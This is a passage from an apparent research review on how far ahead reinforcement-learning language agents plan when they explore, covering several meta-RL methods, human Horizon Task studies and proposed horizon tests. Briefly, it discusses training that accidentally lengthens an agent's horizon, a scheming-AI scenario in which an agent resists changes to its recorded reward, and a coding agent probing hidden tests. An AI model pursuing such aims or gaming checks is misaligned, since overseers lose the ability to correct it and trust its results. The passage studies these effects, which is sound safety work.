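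This calculation ignores LaMer's rule that the agent stops at its first success. An agent that succeeds on its first attempt has no later attempts in which to use what it learned, so exploring is less attractive when the task is easy. The table gives the break-even factor under this rule, assuming that an agent that doesn't explore has the same chance of success in every attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt without exploring | γ_traj must exceed |
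|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 |

Training favors an expensive experiment only if the cross-episode factor, γ_traj, is high enough and there are enough attempts. Suppose each attempt lasts 20 steps, with no early stop and no discounting within it. The trial with a total cost of 5, made on the first step, gains 0.95 during the rest of that attempt and 1 in each later attempt. With γ_traj = 1, training favors the trial if there are at least six attempts in all, and with 0.9, at least seven. With 0.6, the discounted gains from later attempts never add up to more than 1.5, so training would discourage the trial even with a thousand attempts. Unless γ_traj is above 0.80, no number of attempts is enough.

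### What LaMer's agents gained and gave up

LaMer trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with up to three attempts per task and γ_traj set to 0.6. The three main tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; MineSweeper, in which the player opens squares on a board and must avoid hidden mines; and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that fits a description. The baselines were four methods that train on single attempts, and GiGPO was the best of them. LaMer and the baselines used the same number of attempts for each update of the model. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent had solved at least once by the end of each attempt.

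| Task | Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the gains on MineSweeper and Webshop.)

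On MineSweeper, the LaMer agent seems to trade early success for later success. Its success rate was 7.9 percentage points below GiGPO's on the first attempt but 19.3 points above it by the third. Under LaMer's return, ignoring discounting within attempts, the later gains outweigh the initial loss at any γ_traj above about 0.36. The pattern is the same on Webshop, where LaMer was 5.6 points behind at first and 13.9 ahead by the end.

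On Sokoban, though, the LaMer agent sacrificed no performance on its first attempt. When the researchers trained a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Sokoban and MineSweeper, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt. On MineSweeper, it solved 47.7% of boards on that attempt, against 39.1% for GiGPO. LaMer sacrificed early performance in only two of the five comparisons, so its advantage doesn't always come from giving up early success for information.

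Part of LaMer's lead over GiGPO also comes from memory. In the main comparison, the GiGPO agent had no record of its earlier attempts. When it had the same kind of record as LaMer, its third-attempt score on MineSweeper rose to 60.4%, which reduced LaMer's lead from 19 points to 14. The lead fell from 12 points to 8 on Sokoban but grew slightly on Webshop.

Giving later attempts more weight didn't always help. The best cross-episode factor was 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop and about 0.9 on MineSweeper. A higher factor may help on MineSweeper because an opened square gives lasting information about where the mines are. But a high factor also makes the credit for an early action depend more on luck in later attempts.

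What agents learned through LaMer training carried over to some new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the researchers trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. The LaMer agent succeeded on 81.0% of one kind and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for an agent trained on single attempts. LaMer training took about twice as long as single-attempt training because the agent has to finish one attempt before it can start the next.

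### Varied play and the search for information

The LaMer paper also measures how much the agents varied their play. Each agent attempted the same task many times, and the paper calculates the entropy of its move sequences, a measure of how evenly the attempts were spread over different sequences. The untrained model varied its play most. Single-attempt training made the model much more repetitive, while LaMer preserved more of the original variety. The paper interprets this variety as exploration.

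But an agent can vary its play without seeking information. An agent that clicked on random squares would score very high on this measure. The untrained model's play was the most varied of the three, but it solved only 4.5% of MineSweeper boards on its first attempt and 8.6% within three attempts.

Rising success over several attempts is ambiguous for the same reason, because an agent that varies its play gets a new chance with each attempt. If each LaMer attempt at MineSweeper had an independent 44.1% chance of success, the agent would solve 82.5% of boards within three attempts, more than the 74.4% it achieved. Real attempts are not independent, since some boards are harder than others, but chance variation alone could still produce a large rise. GiGPO's agent may have improved so little mainly because it kept making nearly the same moves.

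In Sokoban the agent can see the whole board, so nothing is hidden. It can still learn from a failed attempt that a plan doesn't work, but it could in principle have figured this out by thinking longer.

Changing what the agent remembers gives better evidence. The LaMer agent solved 69.5% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts when it kept only a record of its earlier moves, and 80.5% when it kept only its written reflections. If its attempts varied only at random, what it remembered would make no difference, so the agent was using its memory. This doesn't show that it chose its first moves to have something useful to write down.

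### Counting every success

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler reward in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. Their agent made three attempts at each task, and its reward was the number of attempts that succeeded. This is equivalent to a cross-episode factor of 1. The agent continues after a success, so what it has learned keeps its value. In the invented example, exploring would lose 0.2 successes in the first attempt and gain 0.4 in the next two.

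The researchers trained models on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack, and tested them on two games not used in training. One was a maze in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The other was Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. On the third attempt at Mastermind, an 8-billion-parameter model trained across repeated attempts succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 21% for a model trained on single attempts at the same games and 27% for the untrained model. In the maze, the corresponding figures were 55%, 45% and 22%.

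The Mastermind result is good evidence that including later attempts in the reward matters, because agents trained on single attempts did worse on their third attempt than untrained agents. The maze result is less clear, because most of the increase in exploration came from training on the games, regardless of which attempts the reward covered. Lin and colleagues counted the new positions the agent visited on its second attempt after failing the first. The average was 4.7 with their method, 4.1 with single-attempt training and 1.6 with no training.

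Larger models gained most on the third attempt and least on the first, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, could do worse on the first attempt than a smaller one. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may use more of the first attempt to gather information. The comparison used the version of each model that did best on the third attempt, which probably makes the gains across attempts look somewhat larger.

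Training used only three attempts because a full record of more would not have fit in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. How much an agent can remember from one attempt to the next therefore limits the horizon it can learn, even when the reward covers every attempt equally.

### MAGE: a reward for improvement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed the reward in a different way. An attempt's reward is its improvement on the one before:

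R_n = R(τ_n) − R(τ_(n−1))

Here R(τ_n) is the task reward from attempt n, and the agent's score before the first attempt counts as 0. Without discounting, the improvements add up to the reward from the last attempt, because each earlier reward is added once and subtracted once. Early failures therefore don't lower the agent's total if it succeeds in the end.

MAGE discounts later improvements by a factor of 0.6, the same as LaMer's default. In the invented example, exploring lowers the first attempt's reward by 0.2, raises the improvement from the first attempt to the second by 0.4, and leaves the improvement from the second to the third unchanged. The return changes by −0.2 + 0.4γ, so exploring raises the return when γ is above 0.5. At 0.6, MAGE's reward would favor exploring, while LaMer's narrowly would not. MAGE gives the agent less reason to succeed early, because success in the first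 attempt makes the next improvement smaller. At γ = 0.6, that success adds only 40% of its reward to the return.

Yang and colleagues trained the same small model that LaMer used, and also included games against other players. In these games, the hidden feature of the task is the opponent's style of play. During training, the agent faced a variety of opponents and had to work out each one's style from experience. The table gives success rates, in percent, at the end of the last attempt.

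| Task | GiGPO | LaMer, as rerun by Yang and colleagues | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| WebShop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

On Sokoban, the MAGE agent began at 40.6% and rose to 77.3%. We would expect this slow start from its reward. On WebShop, it rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth attempt. In Kuhn poker, a very small version of the card game, GiGPO also reached what Yang and colleagues describe as the theoretical maximum, so MAGE could not do better.

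To isolate the effect of the reward, the researchers replaced the reward for improvement with a LaMer-style total and kept the rest of their method. On ALFWorld, the total did nearly as well as the reward for improvement. On WebShop, success with the total rose by only about 0.8 points over the attempts, whereas in LaMer's own results it rose by 21 points over three attempts on the same task. The set-ups differed in several ways, including whether the model reasoned at length before acting, so the total reward's failure on WebShop may not generalize. The listed evaluation settings include only one random seed, so small leads such as the one on ALFWorld are uncertain.

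Whether a reward for improvement is appropriate depends on how people will use the agent. If early attempts are rehearsals, such as runs in a simulator, only the final result matters. But if each attempt is a real purchase or laboratory experiment, early failures have a cost that this reward mostly leaves out, so the agent will learn to experiment more than its owner would want.

### When exploration pays but training doesn't produce it

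An agent may not learn to explore even when the reward covers later attempts. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading meta-RL methods failed to train when exploring meant giving up immediate reward, even on simple bandit problems.

A likely reason is that exploring helps only an agent that already knows how to use what it finds. In the invented example, an agent that ignores its earlier attempts loses 0.2 by exploring and gains nothing later, so the program makes exploration rarer. The agent then has less information to practice with. With γ_traj = 1, exploring is worthwhile only if the agent can obtain more than half of the possible later gain, and with γ_traj = 0.9, it needs about 58%.

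*First-Explore, then Exploit* proposes training two separate policies (rules for choosing actions), one to explore and one to exploit what the first has found. The agent combines them when it faces a new task. Language models may need this less, because they can make some use of a record in the prompt even before meta-RL.

### When exploration appears without a reward for it

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether an agent would explore if its only objective was to maximise reward, with no curiosity bonus and no deliberately random actions. They expected exploration to require three conditions: tasks that recur, a memory of earlier attempts, and training that credits actions for later reward.

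The experiments used a three-option bandit task and a gridworld in which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes. After each attempt, a new task replaced the current one with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n attempts on average. The agent was a 3-billion-parameter language model that learned to predict the value of each action and always took the action with the highest predicted value. Results are on a scale where 0 is the average score of random play and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the answer.

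The risk that the task will change acts like extra discounting, as it did in the break-even calculations for short-lived answers. With the cross-episode factor of 0.9 that Rentschler and Roberts used, the weight on the next attempt is 0.9 × (1 − 1/n). The second column of the table gives the corresponding effective horizon.

| Average attempts per task | Effective horizon, in attempts | Bandit score | Gridworld score |
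|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.7 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Shortening the memory had a similar effect. In the bandit, the score fell to about 0 when the memory held only the last 32 tokens. In the gridworld, where each attempt takes more steps, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.120 when the memory shrank from 1,024 tokens to 256. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears if tasks don't recur or the model has no memory.

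The results surprised them when they removed the third condition by setting the cross-episode factor to 0, so that training gave no credit for later attempts. The bandit agent kept exploring and its score hardly changed. The gridworld agent's score dropped from 0.670 to 0.408, but it was still well above random play.

They attribute this to an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, the agent randomly draws one possible value for each option from its beliefs, takes the option with the highest draw, and updates its beliefs on the result. In the running example, the agent would draw a good value for the uncertain option one time in ten, and would try it on those steps. The method doesn't take the horizon into account, so the agent can try uncertain options even on the last step, when it can no longer use what it learns.

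Predicting the average reward, as an ordinary network does, would not have this effect. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their model's predictions varied with the details of a long, messy record, as if drawn at random, and varied less as evidence built up. They found that the agent's choices were unpredictable at first and became more consistent with experience. In the gridworld, reward depends on a whole series of moves, so the model probably predicts its spread less well and the effect is weaker.

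The researchers acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of this account, and their design allows simpler explanations. Before each test, they filled the agent's memory with random play that differed between runs. This could make the agent's first choices vary between runs even if it wasn't sampling from its beliefs. If the random play came from the task under test, it also gave the agent evidence about every option without the agent having to explore, and the agent could score well by exploiting that evidence.

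The training data also came entirely from random actions, so the model saw the results of every option, including those it would not have chosen itself. This avoids the difficulty that *First-Explore, then Exploit* describes, but it does not show whether the agent would have learned to explore from its own experience.

Rentschler and Roberts inferred exploration mainly from reward. With one attempt per task on average, nothing the agent learns can help it later, so a bandit agent would score about 0 whether or not it explored. An agent with a very short memory would also score badly even if it tried every option, because it would forget the results. The low scores therefore show that exploration no longer increased reward, but not that the agent had stopped exploring. For the gridworld, the researchers also mapped where the agent went on one grid over ten runs. In early attempts it moved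 outward from its starting point, and later it kept to paths that led to the goal. In some runs it found the goal by luck and then stopped exploring.

### How training can lengthen the horizon by accident

Rentschler and Roberts deliberately set the cross-episode factor to 0. Developers who want a short-sighted agent may do the same and assume that the agent will ignore later attempts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this assumption can fail. They say that an incentive is present if a behavior would improve performance, and revealed if the training method would lead a capable learner to adopt that behavior. An incentive stays hidden if the method leaves the learner unresponsive to it, but changing the method can reveal it even if the reward stays the same.

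The researchers built a small test in which the agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 on the present step and raises it by 1 on the next. This resembles an experiment that lowers reward now but raises it later, and it is worthwhile when γ is above 0.5. They set γ to 0, so a myopic agent should always defect, and agents trained with a basic learning algorithm did.

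The result changed with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Many of the resulting agents cooperated. A learner that always cooperates receives 0 per step, while one that always defects receives −0.5. Each learner's own updates favored defecting, but selection between learners favored those that had cooperated. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

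Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without selection among a population. They tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0, so that only immediate reward counted. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation following cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection following defection, for −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked at least as good on the present step, although defection always gave a higher immediate reward. This misleading pattern in its data made the agent behave as if it valued future rewards.

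One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, so selection no longer favors the one that cooperated. In most cases this brought cooperation close to its level under the basic algorithm, though it could still reach 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift further and faster, because the system did better when its users became easier to predict. Context swapping did not solve the problem there.

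These were very simple environments, but selection between trained systems is common. A developer may train several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best results over a month of use. This will tend to favor versions that run experiments whose benefits arrive within the month, even if the agents were trained to maximize reward over only an hour. The same could happen with MONA, the method that replaces later reward with an overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's training objective gives an agent an incentive to control only the present step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control every later step of the episode. The proof does not cover a developer who trains several MONA agents and keeps the one with the best results over whole tasks.

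*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, distinguishes what developers think of as an episode from the "incentivized episode", the period that training pushes the agent to care about. The incentivized episode may be longer, and developers can lengthen it by accident if they go back and change the rewards of past episodes. Training could then favor an agent that tries to prevent anyone from ever changing its recorded reward, an aim with no end date. The report therefore warns that anyone who relies on a short episode to limit an agent's plans has to make sure that the limit holds.

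Developers can also create repeated attempts without intending to. Suppose a training episode lets a coding agent submit its program to the same hidden tests ten times, and rewards it if any submission passes. The developer may regard this as a single attempt, but the reward for a later pass will also reinforce early submissions made only to find out what the tests check.

### The horizon that each setup rewards

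The table compares the setups by the period over which an action can earn credit. In the last two rows, agents acted as if they valued rewards beyond the period their own return covered.

| Training setup | Period that earns credit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on single attempts | The rest of the attempt | GiGPO's agent went from 52.0% to 55.1% on MineSweeper over three attempts |
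| MONA | The present step, plus the overseer's approval | Farquhar and colleagues prove that the objective gives no incentive to control later steps |
| LaMer | Up to three attempts, each weighted 0.6 relative to the one before | Lower first-attempt success than GiGPO on two of three tasks, and higher success by the third attempt on all three |
| Number of successes | Three attempts with equal weight | Lin and colleagues report 59% on the third attempt at an unfamiliar game, against 21% for single-attempt training |
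| MAGE | Three attempts, with reduced credit for early success | Yang and colleagues report a rise from 40.6% to 77.3% on Sokoban |
| Recurring tasks, cross-episode factor of 0.9 | About eight attempts, if tasks last 30 on average | Rentschler and Roberts report scores of 0.704 in the bandit and 0.670 in the gridworld |
| Recurring tasks, cross-episode factor of 0 | The present attempt | Little change in the bandit, but 0.408 in the gridworld |
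| Myopic learners with selection between them | The present step for each learner, but longer for the selection | Krueger and colleagues found that many agents gave up reward now for more on the next step |

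## Testing how far ahead an agent looks when it explores

An agent's training is a useful but imperfect guide to its planning horizon. A more direct test is to vary how many times the agent can use an answer and record the number at which it starts giving up reward to get one.

### Finding the switching point

The running example becomes a test if the tester follows these steps:

1. Tell the agent the payoffs and the odds, and that one trial settles the question.
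2. Tell it how many steps will follow the first one. Change only this number, N, from game to game.
3. Use a new uncertain option in every game, so that the agent can't reuse an old answer.
4. Play many games at each N from 0 to 50, in random order.
5. Record what the agent does on the first step. Later steps are harder to interpret, because fewer uses remain and the agent may already know the answer.

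The switching point is the lowest N at which the agent tries the uncertain option in more than half of the games. By the break-even rule, an agent that doesn't discount should start trying it at 9 later uses, and an agent with γ = 0.9 should start at 21. An agent with γ = 0.85 should never try it.

To work back from the switching point to γ, the tester solves

γ + γ² + … + γᴺ = 8

where 8 is the cost of the trial, 0.4, divided by the information dividend, 0.05. An agent that refuses at 20 and begins at 21 has a γ between the solutions for those two values of N.

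| The agent begins when N is | Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | above 0.976 | more than 42 |
| 10 | 0.959 to 0.976 | 24 to 42 |
| 12 | 0.936 to 0.946 | 16 to 18 |
| 15 | 0.916 to 0.921 | 12 to 13 |
| 21 | 0.900 to 0.901 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.892 to 0.893 | 9.3 |
| never | below 0.889 | 9 or less |

This trial costs too little to distinguish between very patient agents. Agents with effective horizons of 50 steps and a million steps both begin at 9. Adding a fee of 4.6 raises the cost to 5 and separates them. An undiscounted agent then begins at 101, one with γ = 0.999 at 106 and one with γ = 0.995 at 140, while one with γ = 0.99 never begins. For impatient agents, the tester can instead cover 0.3 of the original cost, leaving 0.1. An agent with γ = 0.85 then begins at 3 and one with γ = 0.7 at 6.

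### Varying the cost, the reliability and the delay

One switching point is consistent with several kinds of agent, such as one that discounts smoothly and one that counts the next 20 uses in full and ignores the rest. Raising the cost of the trial distinguishes between these two.

| Total cost of the trial | Undiscounted agent begins at | Agent with γ = 0.95 begins at | Agent that counts only the next 20 uses begins at |
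|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 36 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 25 | never | never |

The agent with the cutoff behaves like an undiscounted agent until the cost reaches 1, and then stops exploring. The discounting agent's switching point rises faster and faster as the cost goes up.

The tester can vary the reliability of the evidence by selling the agent a report on the uncertain option for 0.4. The agent then chooses once for all N steps, because if it could choose again at each step, it might skip the report and try the option itself. An undiscounted agent should buy a perfect report when N is at least 9. A report that is right 95% of the time is worth half as much per step, so the agent should buy it only when N is at least 17. A single 80% report, like the single 80% test, is never worth buying. An agent that starts buying all three reports at the same N responds to the number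 of uses but not to the quality of the evidence.

Weak reports also help measure how far ahead an agent looks. Suppose the agent can buy reports that are 80% accurate, one after another, for 0.1 each. An agent that looks only one report ahead refuses the first one at every N, but if it gets a positive report for free, it buys another. Some impatient agents would do the same, so the tester should also offer the perfect report. If the agent buys that at N = 9, impatience can't explain why it never buys a first weak report.

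The tester can vary delay by withholding the trial's result while the agent keeps collecting the safe payoff. If the first improved payoff comes ten steps after the trial instead of one, an agent that doesn't discount still starts exploring once it can use the result 9 times. An agent with γ = 0.95 needs 22 uses instead of 11.

A delay can also help distinguish an agent that is wrong about the odds from one that discounts. An undiscounted agent that wrongly gives the option a 0.05 chance of being good begins exploring at 19, close to the 21 of an agent with γ = 0.9. With the ten-step delay, the mistaken agent still begins at 19, but the discounting agent never begins.

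### The Horizon Task

Psychologists have tested people in a similar way. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Horizon Task, the game with two slot machines in which people make four instructed choices and then either one free choice or six. The points from each machine vary randomly around that machine's average, with a standard deviation of 8.

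The instructed choices let researchers separate two kinds of exploration. When these choices show one payout from one machine and three from the other, the player learns more by choosing the machine seen once. If the player chooses it more often with six free choices ahead than with one, the increase measures directed exploration, which means choosing an option to learn about it.

When the experimenters show two payouts from each machine, neither machine is more informative, so choosing the one with the lower average looks like noise. If such choices become more common with six free choices ahead, the increase measures random exploration, in which more variable behavior leads to discoveries by chance. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* measured only how varied its agents' play was, whereas the Horizon Task tests whether variety increases when there is more time to benefit from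 it.

Both measures use only the first free choice. By later choices, players have usually chosen the better-looking machine more often and so know more about it, which makes it hard to tell whether they are pursuing reward or information. The games with one free choice serve as a baseline. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that this baseline controls for how much each person likes or dislikes ambiguous options, and for how variable their choices are anyway.

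Wilson and colleagues concluded that people can control both information seeking and randomness and use them to explore. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* also provides evidence that the two are separate. It reports that magnetic stimulation of that brain region affected information seeking, or directed exploration, but not random exploration.

The effects can be small. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, gave the task to 82 students, with these average results:

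| First free choice | One free choice | Six free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Less-known machine, after unequal information | 51.5% | 54.9% |
| Machine with the lower average, after equal information | 28.8% | 35.5% |

Randomness clearly increased, but the increase in information seeking was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Only 47 of the 82 students chose the less-known machine more often when they had more choices left.

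A tester who looked only for directed exploration might therefore conclude that many of these people ignored the horizon. But *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that random exploration can come close to optimal performance when done well.

### What the task says about patience

Sadeghiyeh and colleagues also measured how steeply each student discounted money, using 27 choices such as $11 today or $30 in a week. In theory, people who discount more should explore less when they have six choices left, and discounting should make no difference when they have one. Students who discounted more did show less directed exploration (correlation −0.30). However, the correlation between discounting and choosing the less-known machine was −0.01 in games with six free choices and 0.35 in games with one.

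The steep discounters scored low on directed exploration because they already favored the less-known machine when they could not use the information. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been more willing to take risks, but did not measure this. Studies that use the task should report the results for each horizon, not just the difference between them.

A strong link is also unlikely because the time scales differ. The delays in the questionnaire ranged from a week to six months, while the six choices in a game follow each other almost immediately. Even someone who discounts heavily over a month has little reason to care whether points arrive now or a few button presses later. A test of an AI agent should therefore use delays as long as those that matter in deployment, because an agent may plan carefully over 50 messages and still ignore what happens next week.

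### Losses, children and older adults

The horizon also affects exploration when people try to avoid losing points. In one experiment, 34 people played 160 games in which the machines added points and 160 in which they took points away. With six choices ahead, people chose the less-known machine more often, by about the same amount in both versions. They also chose it more often with losses than with gains, whichever horizon they had.

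This extra preference for the unknown probably came from people's prior expectations. Their choices fit a model in which they started out pessimistic about gains and optimistic about losses. People rely more on such expectations when they have seen only one payout from a machine, so the less-known machine looked relatively good in the games with losses. Researchers who tested only the longer horizon would have mistaken this optimism for information seeking.

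*Beyond Rewards* describes earlier findings that American children aged 3 to 8 explored uncertain options at very high rates, even when they had clear instructions to seek rewards, while adults explored less and were more sensitive to the reward they lost by exploring. In the paper's own studies, both children and adults took the value of the information and the time horizon into account, so someone who explores a lot can still be sensitive to the horizon. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* links older age to less random exploration in the Horizon Task.

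The standard task has only two horizons, so it can show that a person responds to the time left but not how far ahead the person looks. A wider range of horizons, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 free choices, would give a switching point.

### Blocking the later action

Another way to find out whether an agent is preparing for something is to make the later action impossible and see whether the preparation stops. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a score:

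link = π(a|s) − π_blocked(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and π_blocked(a|s) is the same probability when the agent plans with a particular later action unavailable. If an agent makes a detour for a key only because the key opens a shortcut, it will skip the detour when the shortcut is closed, and the link score is 1. If it would make the detour anyway, the score is 0.

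The method can distinguish agents that behave identically. In a two-step example from Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, one agent could earn 1 by staying where it is, but it takes 0.5 to move to a place where it can earn 2.5 on the next step. Another agent earns 1.5 for the same first move, so moving is already its best immediate choice. Both agents move, but when the later action is unavailable, only the agent that was giving up immediate reward stays where it is.

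Hüyük and Doshi-Velez used link scores to estimate the planning horizon of drivers in a traffic simulator. The drivers could stay on a main road past ten junctions or leave it at any junction for a highway. The main road was shorter and usually quicker, so staying on it was best when traffic was light. The researchers then closed the road just after the tenth junction. Since every driver would now have to take the highway, the best response was to leave at the first junction and use the higher speed limit for longer.

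Most of the change instead came at the ninth junction, where the share of drivers staying on the main road fell by 25 percentage points. The optimal policy, which the researchers computed with reinforcement learning, changed at the first junction. They conclude that the drivers' collective behavior was rather short-sighted. This conclusion applies to the traffic as a whole, because each driver followed simple rules and nobody planned the overall flow. Late news could have a similar effect, since a driver who learns of a closure only near the end of the road can't respond earlier.

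The first junction showed the opposite change. Before the closure, some drivers had taken the highway immediately to avoid congestion on the main road. The closure diverted other cars, which eased the congestion, so fewer drivers avoided the main road. A link score can therefore reflect indirect effects of a block as well as changes of plan.

We can apply the same method to the running example by announcing that the uncertain option will be unavailable on certain later steps. If an undiscounted agent has 20 later steps, blocking any one of them leaves 19 uses, so the agent still runs the trial and the score for each individual link is 0. If we block the last 13 steps, only seven uses remain and the agent refuses the trial. Information often has many small uses, so the tester has to block whole groups of them. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez acknowledge this limitation in general terms, noting that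 when an action prepares for either of two later ones, blocking just one may reveal nothing.

Blocking has an advantage over shortening the game because it can leave the number of steps and rewards unchanged. An agent that has merely learned to explore in long games will keep exploring after the block, even though it can no longer use the answer.

### Language-model agents that pay for observations

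Most current tests of language-model agents vary the cost of information but not how many times the agent can use it. Ding and colleagues changed the penalties for tests and code runs, and Dong and colleagues changed the cost of a question. In both studies, the agent could use the information for only one final decision, so the results show whether an agent responds to cost but not how far ahead it looks.

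*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a longer investigation, with 200 paid actions per episode. The agent explores a simulated world with five areas. A free introduction teaches it a theory in which every visible object works independently, at its own rate. The theory is exactly right at first, but in each area the agent meets cases the theory can't explain, because several objects can belong to one hidden individual that takes turns acting through them. The agent pays to move, read instruments, wait or change objects. When ten actions remain, it has to predict three numbers that will result from a change it has never seen.

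A script that already knew what to look for could collect the necessary readings and submit a prediction in 39 actions. None of the 11 models in the main comparison got all three numbers right within 200 actions, and neither did Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which ran in their developers' own agent software. In the hardest condition, models in the main comparison gathered the evidence for an average of 5.0 of the 18 possible findings and also drew the correct inference for 2.9. When they had to work out the explanation themselves, they rejected the original theory's central claim in 46.1% of episodes on average but never proposed that the hidden individuals existed.

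In the main comparison, the agents made most of their discoveries early and slowed down well before their budget of actions ran out. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 2,000 actions on one version of the world, but it found no new evidence between action 168 and the appearance of the final question, and simply waited. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had 600 actions on the same version and kept finding evidence after the first 200. Claude Fable 5.1 made one exact prediction, in a run where it had a description of the hidden law's general form and records that grouped related evidence.

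Agents that stop experimenting early may have run out of ideas rather than be planning over a short horizon. Giving agents the description of the law raised the average number of experimental changes they ordered from 5.0 to 14.8 per episode, although the budget and the final question stayed the same. In a separate comparison, making agents keep rival explanations and look for tests that could refute them reduced the number of episodes without any such experiment from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. Neither aid gave the agents a longer future to plan for. Both aids increased discoveries much less than they increased experiments. The description added about one finding per episode, and the rival explanations added only about a quarter of one, which could have been due to chance.

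The design also doesn't make an agent trade off present reward against information, because unused actions earn no points. The researchers could test an agent's planning horizon by awarding points for unused actions and varying how many later predictions depend on the hidden law. A far-sighted agent would then investigate for longer when it had 50 predictions to make than when it had one.

### Long research projects in Station

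Studies of autonomous research give some evidence about whether agents can keep to a plan. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, studied Station, a simulated research community in which six language-model agents choose their own projects, run experiments and read one another's papers. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In three tasks, the agents received the main question of a published paper but not its findings. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for a system in which one central agent delegates the work.

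Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents from giving up too soon. A supervising agent made each researcher agent commit to its proposed direction for a fixed number of ticks, and every 50 ticks the researchers had to pause and reconsider whether their work was important. Removing both mechanisms on one task reduced the share of findings the agents recovered from 75.8% to 57.9% and the average project length from 67.0 ticks to 55.5.

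The agents became more persistent partly because they had to ask permission to change direction, so the extra ticks don't show that they looked further ahead. Agents without the mechanisms still stayed with a project for 55.5 ticks on average, but that could result from a long plan or from many separate decisions to continue. The comparison used three runs of each version on a single task and can't show which of the two mechanisms mattered more.

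Du and Chung also found that the agents tended to choose questions that were easy to investigate over more important ones. In a task about how a type of neural network stores information over time, the agents often tried to improve the network's memory performance, because a score gave them clear feedback, and spent less effort explaining how it remembers and forgets. A short-sighted agent would favor quick feedback, but a patient agent might make the same choice if it couldn't judge which questions were important.

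An agent in Station can stay for at most 150 ticks, after which a successor may inherit its notes. Researchers could use this setup to help separate these explanations by offering agents a choice between a short project and a more valuable long one, and varying how many ticks the agents had left. If an agent near the end of its stay still chose a project that only its successor could finish, its objective would seem to include results after it leaves.

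### Slow growth that looks like impatience

A switching point can also give the wrong horizon when the agent and the tester expect different payoffs. Tannira and Bettencourt show that a decision to wait depends only on the reward's growth rate minus the agent's discount rate, so an agent that expects slower growth behaves exactly like one that discounts more. In the running example, an agent that doesn't discount but expects the benefit of the answer to shrink by 10% per step begins at 21, as does an agent with γ = 0.9 that expects constant payoffs.

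They use retirement to illustrate the difficulty. In their model, people at every level of education discount the future only by the risk of death, which is the same for everyone. The wages of people with more education keep rising until later in life, so they do best to retire later, which makes them appear more patient. Similarly, food that spoils will seem more heavily discounted than money even if a person's discount rate is the same for both.

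Uncertainty about growth has the same effect on a risk-averse agent. In one standard model, the agent subtracts ησ²/2 from the average growth rate, where η measures its risk aversion and σ is the volatility of the reward. If a reward grows by 5% per step on average with a volatility of 20%, an agent with η = 2 treats it as growing by 1%. At a discount rate of 3%, this agent will take the reward now, while a risk-neutral agent will wait.

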